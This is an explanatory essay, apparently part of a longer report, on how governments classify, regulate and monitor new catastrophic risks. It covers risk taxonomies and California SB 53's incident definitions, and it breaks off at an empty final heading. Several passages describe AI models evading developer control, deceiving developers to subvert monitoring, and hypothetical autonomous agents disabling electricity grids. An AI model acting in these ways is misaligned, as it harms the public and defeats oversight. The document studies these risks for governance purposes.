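# Classifying, regulating and monitoring new catastrophic risks

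## Why new catastrophic risks are hard to regulate

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large and often irreversible harm, such as a reactor meltdown, a pandemic, a collapse of the banking system or an asteroid strike. Governments have long managed some of these risks by licensing reactors, setting capital rules for banks and tracking disease outbreaks. New technologies such as nanotechnology, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) add risks for which no such arrangements exist yet. Of the three, AI has the fastest-changing laws at present. Regulators have to decide what to require of the makers of a new technology before anyone knows how likely the harm is or how large it could be.

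### The parts of a risk

Disaster researchers divide a risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. On an icy front step, the *hazard*, or source of possible harm, is the ice. The *exposure* is everyone who has to cross the step. *Vulnerability* is how badly each of them would suffer from a fall, and it is much higher for a man of eighty-five with brittle bones than for his granddaughter. Ice on a step that nobody uses poses no risk, and the owner of a busy step can reduce the risk by salting it, sending people to the side door or putting up a handrail. The *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015*, from the United Nations office for disaster reduction (UNISDR), treats disaster risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and normally expresses it as the probability of a loss within a given period. The same scheme applies to technology, since PreventionWeb's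 *Understanding disaster risk* defines hazards to include human activities as well as natural processes.

Most falls on the step cause a bruise, but a few fracture a skull. Those few make up the *tail risk*, the part of a risk that consists of unlikely but extreme outcomes. Suppose 999 falls in 1,000 cost $50 each and the remaining one costs $2 million. The average fall then costs about $2,050, nearly all of it from the one severe fall. An owner who kept accurate records of 200 falls would have an 82 percent chance of recording no severe falls, in which case they would estimate the average at $50, about forty times too low.

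In that example there are at least true odds to discover, but often there are none that anyone can measure. The American economist Frank Knight separated the two cases in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for chances that someone can measure and "uncertainty" for those that nobody can, though everyday speech calls both risk. Knight wanted to explain why businesses make profits, and argued that a measurable risk is "not in effect an uncertainty at all" because a firm can plan around it. An insurer with fifty years of claims for falls on ice is dealing with risk in this sense, but if it is asked to cover a laboratory that designs new microbes, it is mostly dealing with uncertainty.

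The line between risk and uncertainty is less clear in practice than Knight's wording suggests. Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, cite estimates of the danger from dioxins and furans, two families of toxic pollutants, that can differ 1,600-fold despite resting on the same experimental evidence, because analysts choose different assumptions. For nanomaterials, toxicologists often lack a working model. Their models predict the toxicity of common chemicals quite reliably from structure, but fail for most nanomaterials, whose toxicity also depends on size and surface. Most agencies prefer to estimate a risk first and then reduce it to an acceptable level, but when estimates differ 1,600-fold, this procedure can justify either a ban or no action.

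### Emerging risks and catastrophic ones

The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a body in Lausanne that advises governments and firms, calls a risk *emerging* if it is new, or if it is familiar but appears in unfamiliar conditions. IRGC's *Guidelines for Emerging Risk Governance* (2015) describe three ways this happens. A new product may have effects nobody has studied yet, as with synthetic biology. Systems that people understand separately, such as power grids and telecommunications, may become so interdependent that a fault in one spreads to the other. Or an old technology may stay the same while its setting changes, because the equipment ages or its operators grow complacent. In practice, all three kinds of risk are marked by a lack of evidence, and ISO's *Risk management* (2023), a technical specification from the international standards body, also describes emerging risks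 as new and short of data.

"Emerging" therefore describes what people know about a risk, and a risk becomes less emerging as they learn more about it. IRGC places emerging and familiar risks on a continuum, and notes that a risk can be familiar to one manager and new to another. "Catastrophic" describes the size of the harm, and each legislature that uses the word in a law sets its own figure for how much harm qualifies. A risk can easily have one property without the other.

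A reactor meltdown is a catastrophic risk but not a new one, since engineers have decades of experience operating nuclear plants and have studied the accidents closely. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson estimates that the worst accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, caused roughly 35 deaths soon afterwards, with about 4,000 early cancer deaths projected among some five million people who received lower doses.

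Self-driving cars were a new risk but not a catastrophic one when Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, asked why American safety regulators had not yet written rules for them. There was little record from which to estimate how often the cars would crash. But a crash harms only the people in and around a few vehicles, and regulators can take an unsafe model off the road afterwards.

Much of the professional guidance on emerging risks is of limited help with risks that are both new and catastrophic. IRGC says in a footnote that its three types of emerging risk do not exclude low-probability, high-consequence risks but were not designed to anticipate them. Kolt (2024) argues that policymakers should attend to large, long-term risks from AI as well as present harms such as biased lending algorithms, and cites COVID-19 as an example of the harm that can follow when catastrophic tail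 events are overlooked.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the standard account of why new technologies are hard to regulate. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it, but they do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

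Wansley explains how the second half of the dilemma arises for American agencies. An agency must gather extensive information before it can lawfully issue a rule, so it waits while a technology's effects remain unclear. Meanwhile, small firms merge into an industry with money and political allies. By the time the agency has the evidence it needs, it faces organized opposition that it would not have faced a few years earlier.

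Societies have regulated technology much more successfully than the dilemma implies, since taken literally it would make such regulation futile. Parson finds that they have managed three types of technological risk comparatively well: risks that work through familiar mechanisms even when the technology is new, risks from systems whose designers and operators build precaution into equipment and routines, and risks that come from scientific research itself rather than from the technology that people later deploy. Ordinary pollution is an example of the first type. Even if much about a new engine is poorly understood, its exhaust consists of known substances that behave in known ways, so regulators can understand the risk without understanding the whole technology. Pollution controls came late but still worked. Parson cites estimates that US deaths from respiratory illness due to coal-fired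 power fell from 23,600 a year in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened.

Nuclear power is Parson's leading example of built-in precaution. It is a more surprising success because Collingridge considered it the strongest example of the dilemma. Parson reports that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to no projected deaths from radiation, and that the projected number for Fukushima in 2011 rounds to zero, though the evacuation killed about fifty ill and elderly people. Parson attributes this safety record to layers of backup equipment and the small number of plants, each run by a technically competent organization.

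The reassurance from these cases probably applies only weakly to new catastrophic risks. Pollution does its damage gradually, so regulators could count the deaths while they tightened the rules. Parson grants that catching up late counts as success only where the environment can withstand the delay and nothing collapses suddenly or permanently, a condition that catastrophic risks tend not to meet. The nuclear record depended on having few sites to monitor. Parson's list of harder cases includes technologies with diffuse and weakly defined capabilities, and those whose danger depends heavily on how people respond to them. Both descriptions fit AI better than nuclear reactors.

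As Genus and Stirling stress, much of Collingridge's 1980 book is about how to keep a technology *corrigible*, meaning easy to correct once a mistake comes to light. A society can keep several technical options open so that it doesn't depend on any one of them, and can prefer many small installations to a few very large ones. These choices concern the technology as much as the law, and someone has to make them early, when they look like needless expense.

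### The pacing problem

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls a related difficulty the *pacing problem*. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), he describes it as a situation in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". Unlike Collingridge's dilemma, which would exist even if a technology stopped changing at launch, the pacing problem arises because technologies keep changing. Even a regulator who knew everything about today's version would face a different one next year. As a result, some products are covered by rules that fit their predecessors, and others aren't covered by any rules.

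New risks are also harder to regulate because institutions are slow to change existing rules. *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* (Thierer, 2022) cites a 2017 Deloitte survey, which found that 68 percent of US federal regulations had never been updated and another 17 percent had been updated only once. Some of these rules may still be right, and the survey result does not separate them from the obsolete ones. But *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) gives a plausible explanation of why rules go unchanged: agreement on a rule is hard to reach, so institutions prefer to leave it alone even when new evidence points to a change.

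Some scholars think that worrying about law lagging behind technology does more damage than the lag itself. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that from the printing press to ChatGPT, wonder at inventions has repeatedly turned to fear and then to legislation. Dickinson argues that the resulting laws protect established firms, discourage experiments and replace old legal principles with brittle special rules. Marchant and Stevens share part of this concern. They object that precaution, which restricts a technology until it is shown to be safe, usually ignores the benefits people lose in the meantime. They put more weight on *resilience*, the capacity to recover after harm.

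The disagreement narrows considerably when the possible harm is catastrophic. Marchant and Stevens accept that the case for acting in advance is much stronger where the likely risks are serious and irreversible. Thierer, who favors informal and flexible governance for most technologies, also counts irreversible and catastrophic harms among those that best justify precautionary limits. This leaves open the harder question of how a regulator can tell in advance which technologies could cause such harm when the evidence is missing.

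### Four features of emerging technologies

Rowell and Wiener (2026) argue that emerging technologies often have at least four features that affect how governments should regulate them: little information at the start, repeated change, possible extreme outcomes, and reactions to the regulation itself. Their paper, *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, came out of the Regulatory Studies Center at George Washington University in September 2026.

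A regulator with little information cannot weigh the costs of a rule against its benefits, and may be unable to meet the legal burden that Wansley describes. When a product changes repeatedly, the information goes out of date. A test or limit that suits one generation of a product can miss the danger in the next, or burden a product that has become safe. For both problems, Rowell and Wiener recommend adaptive regulation as the default, in which officials review a rule periodically and update it as they learn. One form is planned adaptation, in which officials commit to reviewing the rule and also work to gather new evidence.

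Extreme outcomes create a different difficulty, because regulators can learn little about them from the ordinary record, as with the 200 falls on the icy step. Extreme outcomes can also be extremely good, so a ban may forfeit a very large benefit. Adaptive regulation is poorly suited to them because it improves rules by learning from experience, and the first experience of a catastrophe may come too late to be of use. Rowell and Wiener therefore treat extreme outcomes separately, and advise regulators to specify the outcomes they fear and work through scenarios before any of them occurs.

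Reactions are easy to overlook because they begin only once a rule exists. The firms and people it governs may find a way around it or campaign against it. For example, if a duty applies only to products of a certain size or larger, a firm has a reason to build just below that size, and a forecast of the rule's effects that assumed products would stay the same will be too optimistic. Rowell and Wiener advise preparing to cope with some of the harm as well as to prevent it.

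### Naming, revising and watching

Regulators of a new catastrophic risk therefore have three tasks. They have to name and grade the risk precisely enough for a company to tell whether a duty applies. They have to revise the rules as the technology and the evidence change. And they have to watch for danger, which requires an organization with a standing duty to collect and report evidence.

Classification, regulation and monitoring each achieve little without the other two. Suppose a legislature defines a dangerous product only by its size. A few years later, small products may be able to do what only large ones could do before. If nobody is monitoring them, the legislature will not find out, and if nobody has authority to revise the definition, finding out will not help. In a scheduled review, reviewers without fresh evidence can only repeat the original guess, and without an agreed scale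 of severity they will spend the review arguing about whether things have got worse. A monitoring body needs a definition of a serious event to know which of the odd things it sees deserve an alarm. It also needs someone with the power to change a rule when the alarm is real, or officials will agree with its warning and still follow the old rule.

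## Shared classes for risks without precedent

Suppose autonomous AI agents, programs that plan and act without a person approving each step, disable electricity grids in several countries at once. An energy regulator might treat this as a blackout, a cybersecurity agency as an attack, and an AI regulator as a product failure. Each would use its own powers and might assume that one of the others was in charge.

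A *risk class* is a group of risks that share a feature. A good set of classes lets officials classify an unfamiliar risk and look up which agency and tools apply to it. It also helps them find gaps, because a class with no agency or rule is easy to notice.

The feature officials use to group risks affects which remedies they consider. Grouping by source puts the grid failure with other AI failures and directs attention to the companies that build the agents. Grouping by pathway puts it with computer worms and bank runs, which also spread through networks, and suggests putting barriers between parts of the network. Grouping by consequence puts it with ice storms and solar storms, which can also cut off power, and favors backup generators. Whether software or weather caused the failure matters little to a hospital planning for a week without electricity, but the AI regulator almost has to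 start with the cause.

### Systems, spread and failed prevention

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2024) sorts risks by both consequence and pathway, and adds the human failures that let a disaster happen. The scheme covers events that could kill a significant portion of humanity. Avin, Wintle and colleagues developed it at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and first published it in 2018.

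An analyst using the scheme starts with the *critical system* that a threat would damage. This is any system or process whose disturbance beyond some limit could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Avin and colleagues arrange these systems in seven groups, from physical and biogeochemical systems at the bottom, through cells, anatomy and whole organisms, to ecological and "sociotechnological" systems at the top. Higher systems depend on lower ones. Food supply, health care and utilities are near the top. They keep the population at its present size and help it recover from shocks.

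The next step is to identify how the damage would spread around the world, since a crop failure in one region is not a global catastrophe. Some threats spread through natural systems, as dust does through the atmosphere. Others spread through networks that people have built, such as air routes and the internet. A third group, called replicators, spread by copying themselves, and they include viruses, computer worms and infectious ideas. These mechanisms can combine, as in a modern pandemic, where a pathogen copies itself and travels along air routes.

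Finally, the analyst asks how prevention or mitigation would fail, and whether the failure would lie with individuals, relations between people, institutions or the arrangements above institutions. Avin and colleagues use the Fukushima nuclear accident as an example of institutional failure, because the Japanese authorities that supervised the nuclear industry also had to promote it. This step can separate risks that otherwise look identical. For example, a pandemic that starts because a government neglected veterinary surveillance may damage the same systems and spread in the same way as one that starts with a laboratory leak, but the two need different preventive measures.

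The scheme is most useful for finding connections between risks that are hard to see in a list of sources. Avin and colleagues placed eight scenarios in a grid of critical systems and spread mechanisms. Asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars have unrelated causes, but all three could block sunlight for years and cause mass starvation. Ways of producing food without sunlight would therefore help after any of them, and may deserve more attention than studying any one of them would suggest.

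The grid leaves out the failures of prevention; including them would split each scenario into many finer ones. It also contains no probabilities. Avin and colleagues accept that a measure useful against several risks does not automatically deserve priority, because its cost, its effectiveness and the likelihood of each risk also matter.

### Six classes from Greek myth

In *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, Klinke and Renn (2006) apply a scheme from the German Advisory Council on Global Change to risks whose effects extend across borders and sectors. Probability is central to the scheme, and they assess it first, along with the extent of damage. They then consider how uncertain the estimates are, how widely the damage would spread, how long it would last, whether it would be reversible and how long it would take to appear. They also consider whether the people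 who bear the risk receive the benefits, and how much public conflict the risk would cause.

Classifying risks by many criteria could produce too many classes to manage. Klinke and Renn limit theirs to six, each named after a figure or object in Greek myth and defined by one or more extreme features.

| Class | Defining features | Examples | Main strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Very low probability, very large damage | Nuclear power, large chemical plants, dams | Science-based |
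| Cyclops | Large and fairly well-known damage, uncertain probability | Earthquakes, new infectious diseases | Science-based, with some precaution |
| Pythia | Uncertain probability and uncertain damage | Sudden climate shifts, some uses of genetic engineering in farming | Precautionary |
| Pandora's box | Widespread, lasting and irreversible damage | Environmental changes whose harm becomes clear only after they have spread | Precautionary |
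| Cassandra | High probability and large damage, after a long delay | Gradual climate change, loss of biodiversity | Discursive |
| Medusa | Strong public fear, little danger in most experts' view | Electromagnetic fields | Discursive |

Science-based strategies suit risks whose complicated causes experts can largely work out through study. Under a precautionary strategy, officials act before they have proof. Discursive strategies use public discussion to build awareness and trust when people ignore a danger or fear one that experts consider small. Klinke and Renn aim to bring each risk into a "normal" area where routine management is enough, rather than reduce it to zero.

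A risk's class in this scheme depends partly on current knowledge. If research showed that a Pythia risk could do only limited damage, officials could treat it with less caution. Classifying risks this way suits emerging risks because knowledge about them changes quickly, but it also means that two agencies with different evidence can put the same risk in different classes.

### The grid failure under both schemes

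In Avin and colleagues' scheme, the grid failure damages the electricity supply, a sociotechnological system that hospitals, water pumps and food storage depend on. The agents spread the damage through digital networks, and they are also replicators if they can copy themselves to new machines. Prevention may have failed because a control-room operator trusted an agent too much, because a utility connected its controls to the internet to save money, or because no international body had the power to order a shutdown of agents running abroad.

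The resulting advice is mostly about the grid. Utilities should separate their control networks from public ones and practice restarting by hand, and hospitals should store fuel. Avin and colleagues include "digital resilience" among the six risk-reduction strategies they map. Much of this advice would be worth following even if AI agents never attacked anything, because human hackers and faulty software can disable the same equipment.

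Under Klinke and Renn's scheme, the probability counts as highly uncertain because there is no record of such events from which to estimate it. That rules out Damocles, which requires good reason to think the probability low. The extent of the damage is harder to judge. An analyst who relies on past blackouts, which give a fair idea of what a few days without power would do, would choose Cyclops. Someone who doubts that engineers could remove the agents, or restore the grids while the agents were still active, would consider the damage uncertain too and choose Pythia.

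For Cyclops risks, the main advice is to research the probability, with some precaution, while for Pythia risks the advice is precaution. That could mean keeping autonomous agents away from grid controls, or limiting their release, until developers can show that the agents are safe. This advice is mostly about the agents, and it could impose large costs on companies whose products would never have harmed a grid.

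A government that couldn't afford to follow both sets of advice would have to choose between strengthening the grid and restraining the agents, and neither scheme settles that choice. Avin's is probably the better starting point, because it identifies the people who need to be involved and the measures that help whatever the cause. Klinke and Renn's classes can then help officials decide how much evidence to demand before restricting the technology. Choosing between Cyclops and Pythia still requires judgment, but officials can at least see that they disagree about the extent of the damage.

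### Classes made for AI

Both schemes predate today's AI systems. More recent classifications designed for AI are much more detailed about sources and types of harm.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) took its categories from existing policies, eight from governments in the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 in which nine AI developers restrict how people may use their models. The researchers extracted every risk named in these documents, line by line, and merged different wordings of the same risk. They grouped the resulting 314 specific risks into 45 categories, then grouped those into 16 broader ones, and those into four. They did all of this by hand, without language models, to avoid invented content.

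The number of risks in a group is a poor guide to how dangerous that group is. Of the 314 risks, 145 are in the legal and rights group, but 132 of those come from pairing every item on one list with every item on another, such as each kind of privacy violation with each kind of sensitive data. Only 38 are system and operational risks, which include attacks on computer systems.

The comparison between documents is more informative. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, warned against uses that harm workers' rights and job quality, but none of the company policies did. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* found 23 mid-level categories in the EU's AI Act and data protection law, counting their non-binding explanatory passages, but only seven that carried mandatory requirements under the AI Act. Only six of 13 sets of company policies explicitly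 discussed the unsafe autonomous operation of systems, the category closest to the grid failure. However, the paper leaves out the company documents most directly concerned with catastrophe, the scaling policies that govern the release of models with dangerous capabilities.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, covers catastrophic risks alone and describes each by seven features:

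- *Intent*: whether anyone means to cause the harm.
- *Competency*: whether the AI does something harmful well or fails at something useful.
- *Entity*: whether the risk comes from humans, AI or both.
- *Polarity*: whether one agent or several are involved.
- *Linearity*: whether causes follow one another in a simple chain or interact and feed back.
- *Reach*: whether the effects fall mainly on those involved or also on outsiders.
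- *Order*: whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one.

Chin applies these features to six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offense, sudden loss of control over AI, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and conflict between states. The features point to remedies, much as the classes do for Klinke and Renn. For example, intentional misuse calls for checks on who the customers are, and interacting causes call for methods that analyze a whole system instead of each part.

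Some of the labels are doubtful. Chin classes the reach of biological and other mass-casualty weapons as "internalized", meaning the harm falls mostly on those directly involved, although a released pathogen would mostly harm people who had nothing to do with it. The paper also labels the competency involved in gradual loss of control "variable" in one place and "competent" in another. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective. Because the labels vary even within one paper, agencies that adopted them would need much more detailed instructions.

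The largest collection is MIT's AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks drawn from existing classifications. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024) built it because researchers often use one word for different problems. "Privacy", for instance, can refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. The first version, in August 2024, held about 770 risk categories from 43 documents. Version 4, announced in December 2025, has 1,725 categories from 74 documents (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025).

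Slattery and colleagues sort these entries in two ways. Their causal taxonomy classifies risks by whether a human or an AI causes them, whether the result is intended, and whether they occur before or after the AI is released. Their domain taxonomy groups risks by type of hazard or harm into seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious use, and 24 subdomains. A risk may belong to several domains. The grid failure could count as a cyberattack if someone ordered it, as AI pursuing its own goals if nobody did, or as a *multi-agent risk* if it arose from the way several agents interacted.

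The repository is good at showing what people have overlooked. The average source document covers only eight of the 24 subdomains, and just 7 percent cover multi-agent risks. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, worked with the MIT team to map more than 1,000 governance documents to these and other classes (*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026). Multi-agent risks were again among the least covered. A language model classified the documents, and the MIT team warns that most of them are American and that the model tended to overstate their coverage. This overstatement makes the gaps more believable but casts some doubt on the finding that "governance failure" is among the best-covered subjects.

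The repository cannot be used to rank risks, because it doesn't record their likelihood or severity. Slattery and colleagues also haven't tested whether independent users would put a new risk in the same class. Their paper numbers cyberattacks and weapons as subdomain 4.2 and fraud as 4.3, but the project's main web page, MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, reverses the numbers. Two agencies that exchanged codes instead of names could therefore confuse these classes.

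### How separate agencies come to share classes

Other organizations have begun to use the MIT classes voluntarily. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, lists them among its taxonomies. Agencies can go much further when they have a practical reason to agree, as they have in chemical safety.

Before 2003, countries labeled the same chemical differently. A substance that kills half of test rats at an oral dose of 257 milligrams per kilogram of body weight was "toxic" under US workplace rules but "harmful" under European rules. The UN's 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro called for a single system. The International Labour Organization led the work on labels and safety sheets. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, worked on health and environmental hazards, and a UN committee on the transport of dangerous goods worked on physical hazards such as explosiveness.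 The UN published the resulting *Globally Harmonized System* in 2003. It places the same substance in category 3 for acute toxicity, which covers oral doses above 50 and up to 300 milligrams per kilogram, and the label bears a skull and crossbones and the word "Danger".

Trade gave governments and companies a reason to adopt the system. Exporters had to classify and label a product separately for each market, and a shared system let them do much of that work once. A country with no system of its own could adopt a finished one. Governments may also choose which parts of the system to adopt, though they are supposed to keep the criteria within each part unchanged.

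As a result, labels still differ. The European Union and the US workplace regulator both left out the mildest category of acute toxicity. The US regulator also left out environmental hazards, which are outside its authority. In 2023 the EU added classes of its own, including one for chemicals that disrupt hormones. American pesticide labels still follow separate rules.

Disaster agencies had a different reason to agree on shared definitions. The Sendai Framework, a disaster-risk agreement that UN member states adopted in 2015, covers technological and biological hazards as well as natural ones, and governments report their losses under it. Those reports are hard to compare if each country defines a flood or a chemical spill in its own way. The UN disaster office (UNDRR) and the International Science Council, which represents scientific academies and unions, convened experts from UN agencies,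 universities and other bodies. In 2020 the group published a list of 302 hazards in eight groups, from weather to societal hazards. Where a specialist agency already had an accepted definition, the experts generally used it, so meteorologists, for example, could keep their own terms.

Countries don't have to use the list, and many keep their own categories in loss databases and national risk registers. The list also sorts mainly by source, so it would split the grid failure between entries such as malware and power outages. An official would have to notice that these entries described one event.

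AI regulators have a weaker basis for agreement than chemical regulators had. Most AI classes rest on verbal descriptions, whereas chemical classes rest on measurements that different laboratories can repeat. Choosing the wrong AI class also usually has no consequences, while a wrong chemical label can stop a shipment at the border. Shared incident reporting would probably help most, because agencies would have to agree on what to count in order to pool their reports.

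### Novel risks, compound risks and agencies with different needs

Some critics object that fixed classes make officials overlook risks that do not fit. Compound risks are especially easy to miss. Chin gives the example of an AI race between states that ends with an authoritarian regime using AI to hack an autonomous weapons system. If this were filed under cyber offense alone, arms control officials might never see it.

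Regulators can reduce the problem by allowing a risk to have several classes and by looking for untried combinations, as Avin and colleagues recommend. They can also keep a class for risks that fit nowhere else and track how fast it grows. In the causal taxonomy of Slattery and colleagues, 21 percent of the coded risks have "other" as their cause, either because the source document was unclear or because the risk arises from humans and AI together. Classes can change too. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) listed 23 subdomains, and the team has since added multi-agent risks as a 24th. These measures don't guarantee that anyone will foresee a truly novel risk, as Avin and colleagues concede. Schemes built from existing policies are the most likely to miss one, because they include only risks that some policy already covers.

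Agencies need different classes because they have different jobs. A transport inspector needs to know whether a chemical could explode in a truck, while a factory inspector also needs to know whether years of exposure cause cancer. Political differences between governments can be greater. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* includes "subverting state power" because Chinese rules name it, and notes that forcing companies to avoid some such risks amounts to censorship. Many governments would not accept a shared list that all of them had to enforce in full.

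Agencies could adopt a workable compromise based on the chemical system, sharing definitions but choosing which classes to use and what duties to attach. For example, an energy regulator and an AI regulator could both classify the grid failure as a multi-agent risk. The energy regulator could require manual controls at power stations, and the AI regulator could require developers to test how their agents interact. They would still need the same definition of a multi-agent risk to use each other's incident reports.

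## How laws define catastrophe, and how the definitions fared in 2026

An official who misclassifies a risk can reclassify it later, but a mistake in a legal definition is harder to correct because the definition determines whether a company must report to the government and whether the state can fine the company for not reporting.

Most such definitions combine several elements. Suppose a law required builders to report any bridge collapse that killed more than ten people and that faulty design helped to cause, unless it happened during an earthquake. The threshold of harm is more than ten deaths, and it applies to each collapse separately, so five collapses with three deaths each would not qualify. The law also requires a causal contribution ("helped to cause"), limits the pathway to faulty design, and excludes collapses during earthquakes. A builder who successfully disputes any one of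 these elements does not have to report the collapse.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses all five elements. It governs companies that train *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which the law identifies by the amount of computation used to train them. These companies must assess dangers that meet the law's definition of "catastrophic risk" and report events that meet its definition of "critical safety incident." AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public archive of AI laws, contains the enacted text.

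### Catastrophic risk in SB 53

To qualify, an event would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or damage or destroy property at a cost of over $1 billion. Deaths and serious injuries count equally, so an event that seriously burned 51 people would be large enough even if nobody died. A catastrophic risk need not have harmed anyone yet, but it must be "foreseeable and material". The law doesn't set a probability for either word, so a company that puts the chance of a disaster at one in 10,000 has to decide for itself whether that is material.

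The harm must also arise from "a single incident". If a model stole $2 million from each of 1,000 businesses over a year, the losses would total $2 billion, but its developer could argue that these were 1,000 separate incidents. Slow harms fit this requirement even less well, because a gradual loss of control over AI, one of Chin's six catastrophic risks, may not include any event that counts as an incident.

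The causal element is fairly broad. A developer's work only has to "materially contribute" to the harm, so a model's contribution can count even if a terrorist is mainly to blame. Because the work can be development, storage or use as well as release, a model that nobody outside the company has used can count as a catastrophic risk.

The pathways restrict the definition much more. A frontier model has to do at least one of three things:

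- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Autonomous agents that disabled several countries' electricity grids would fit the description of an unsupervised cyberattack. If a criminal gang closely directed the same agents, the attack would probably fall outside the definition, even though the damage could be identical. The definition would probably also exclude a case in which a model mistakenly gave hundreds of hospital patients the wrong dose.

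Developers also do not have to count three kinds of risk. One is risk from information that people can already find in similar form outside an AI model, which lets a developer argue that its model only repeated a textbook. The other two are risk from lawful activity by the federal government and harm that the model caused in combination with other software, if the model did not contribute materially to that harm.

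### Critical safety incidents and their deadlines

SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- *Theft or tampering*: someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, or alters or removes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- *Catastrophic harm*: a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- *Loss of control*: a frontier model escapes control and causes death or bodily injury.
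- *Deception*: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This has to happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Theft or loss of control is reportable if it injures even one person. Deception is the only kind of reportable incident that requires no harm, but a company has to apply the whole definition of catastrophic risk to decide whether that risk has increased.

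A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Both deadlines run from discovery, so they may never apply to a company that monitors its models badly. The report, which can be very short, gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the company was using the model internally. The public cannot obtain the report under the state's open-records law, but from January 2027 the office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized summary every year.

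### From 100 people to 50

SB 53 followed Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, an earlier bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut models down. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 2025 hearing, describes an early version of the new bill, which set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 100 people. The enacted law still counts both deaths and serious injuries, but it lowers the threshold to more than 50 people and keeps the $1 billion figure. The committee's synopsis makes this change look larger than it was because it shortens the early threshold to "more than 100 deaths", leaving out serious injuries.

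The lower figure alone made the law stricter, but most of the other changes to the definitions narrowed it. The July text counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would probably have covered the 1,000 small thefts. It also covered models that only assisted in a cyberattack, so it would have included the criminal gang's attack on the grid.

The July list of incidents was much broader too. Companies would have had to report stolen model weights even if nobody was hurt, loss of control even if it caused only financial or property damage, and deception even without evidence that catastrophic risk had increased. In September, a second analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also titled *SB 53* (2025), listed how legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They had limited several kinds of incident to those that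 cause actual harm, and had stopped counting a fall in share value as property loss. These changes mattered more in 2026 than the figure of 50.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Governments had little experience with legal definitions of catastrophe when California passed SB 53. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI.

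New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely followed California's law. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds that all three laws define "critical safety incident" identically. The main difference is in the usual reporting period. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the New York and Illinois laws shorten it to 72 hours and take effect at the beginning of 2027.

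| | California | New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Smallest harm to people that counts | One bodily injury, or none in cases of deception | Same as California | One death or serious harm to one person's health |
| Damage without injury | More than $1 billion, by a listed pathway | Same as California | Serious harm to property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
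| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |

The EU's AI Act separates the large risks that companies must manage from the smaller events they must report. It defines a *systemic risk* as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through products that use the models. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require a single event, so slow harms can qualify. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply, names four systemic risks. Three of them (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks) resemble the pathways in California's SB 53. The fourth, harmful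 manipulation of people, has no counterpart there.

A *serious incident* can be much smaller. The definition that the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes includes an AI malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one death. It also includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, which no American definition mentions. It is narrower on critical infrastructure, where disruption must be both serious and irreversible. A three-day blackout that engineers repaired might not qualify on that ground, though it would if a hospital patient died. DLA Piper reports that industry has widely criticized many of the terms as vague or undefined.

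### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

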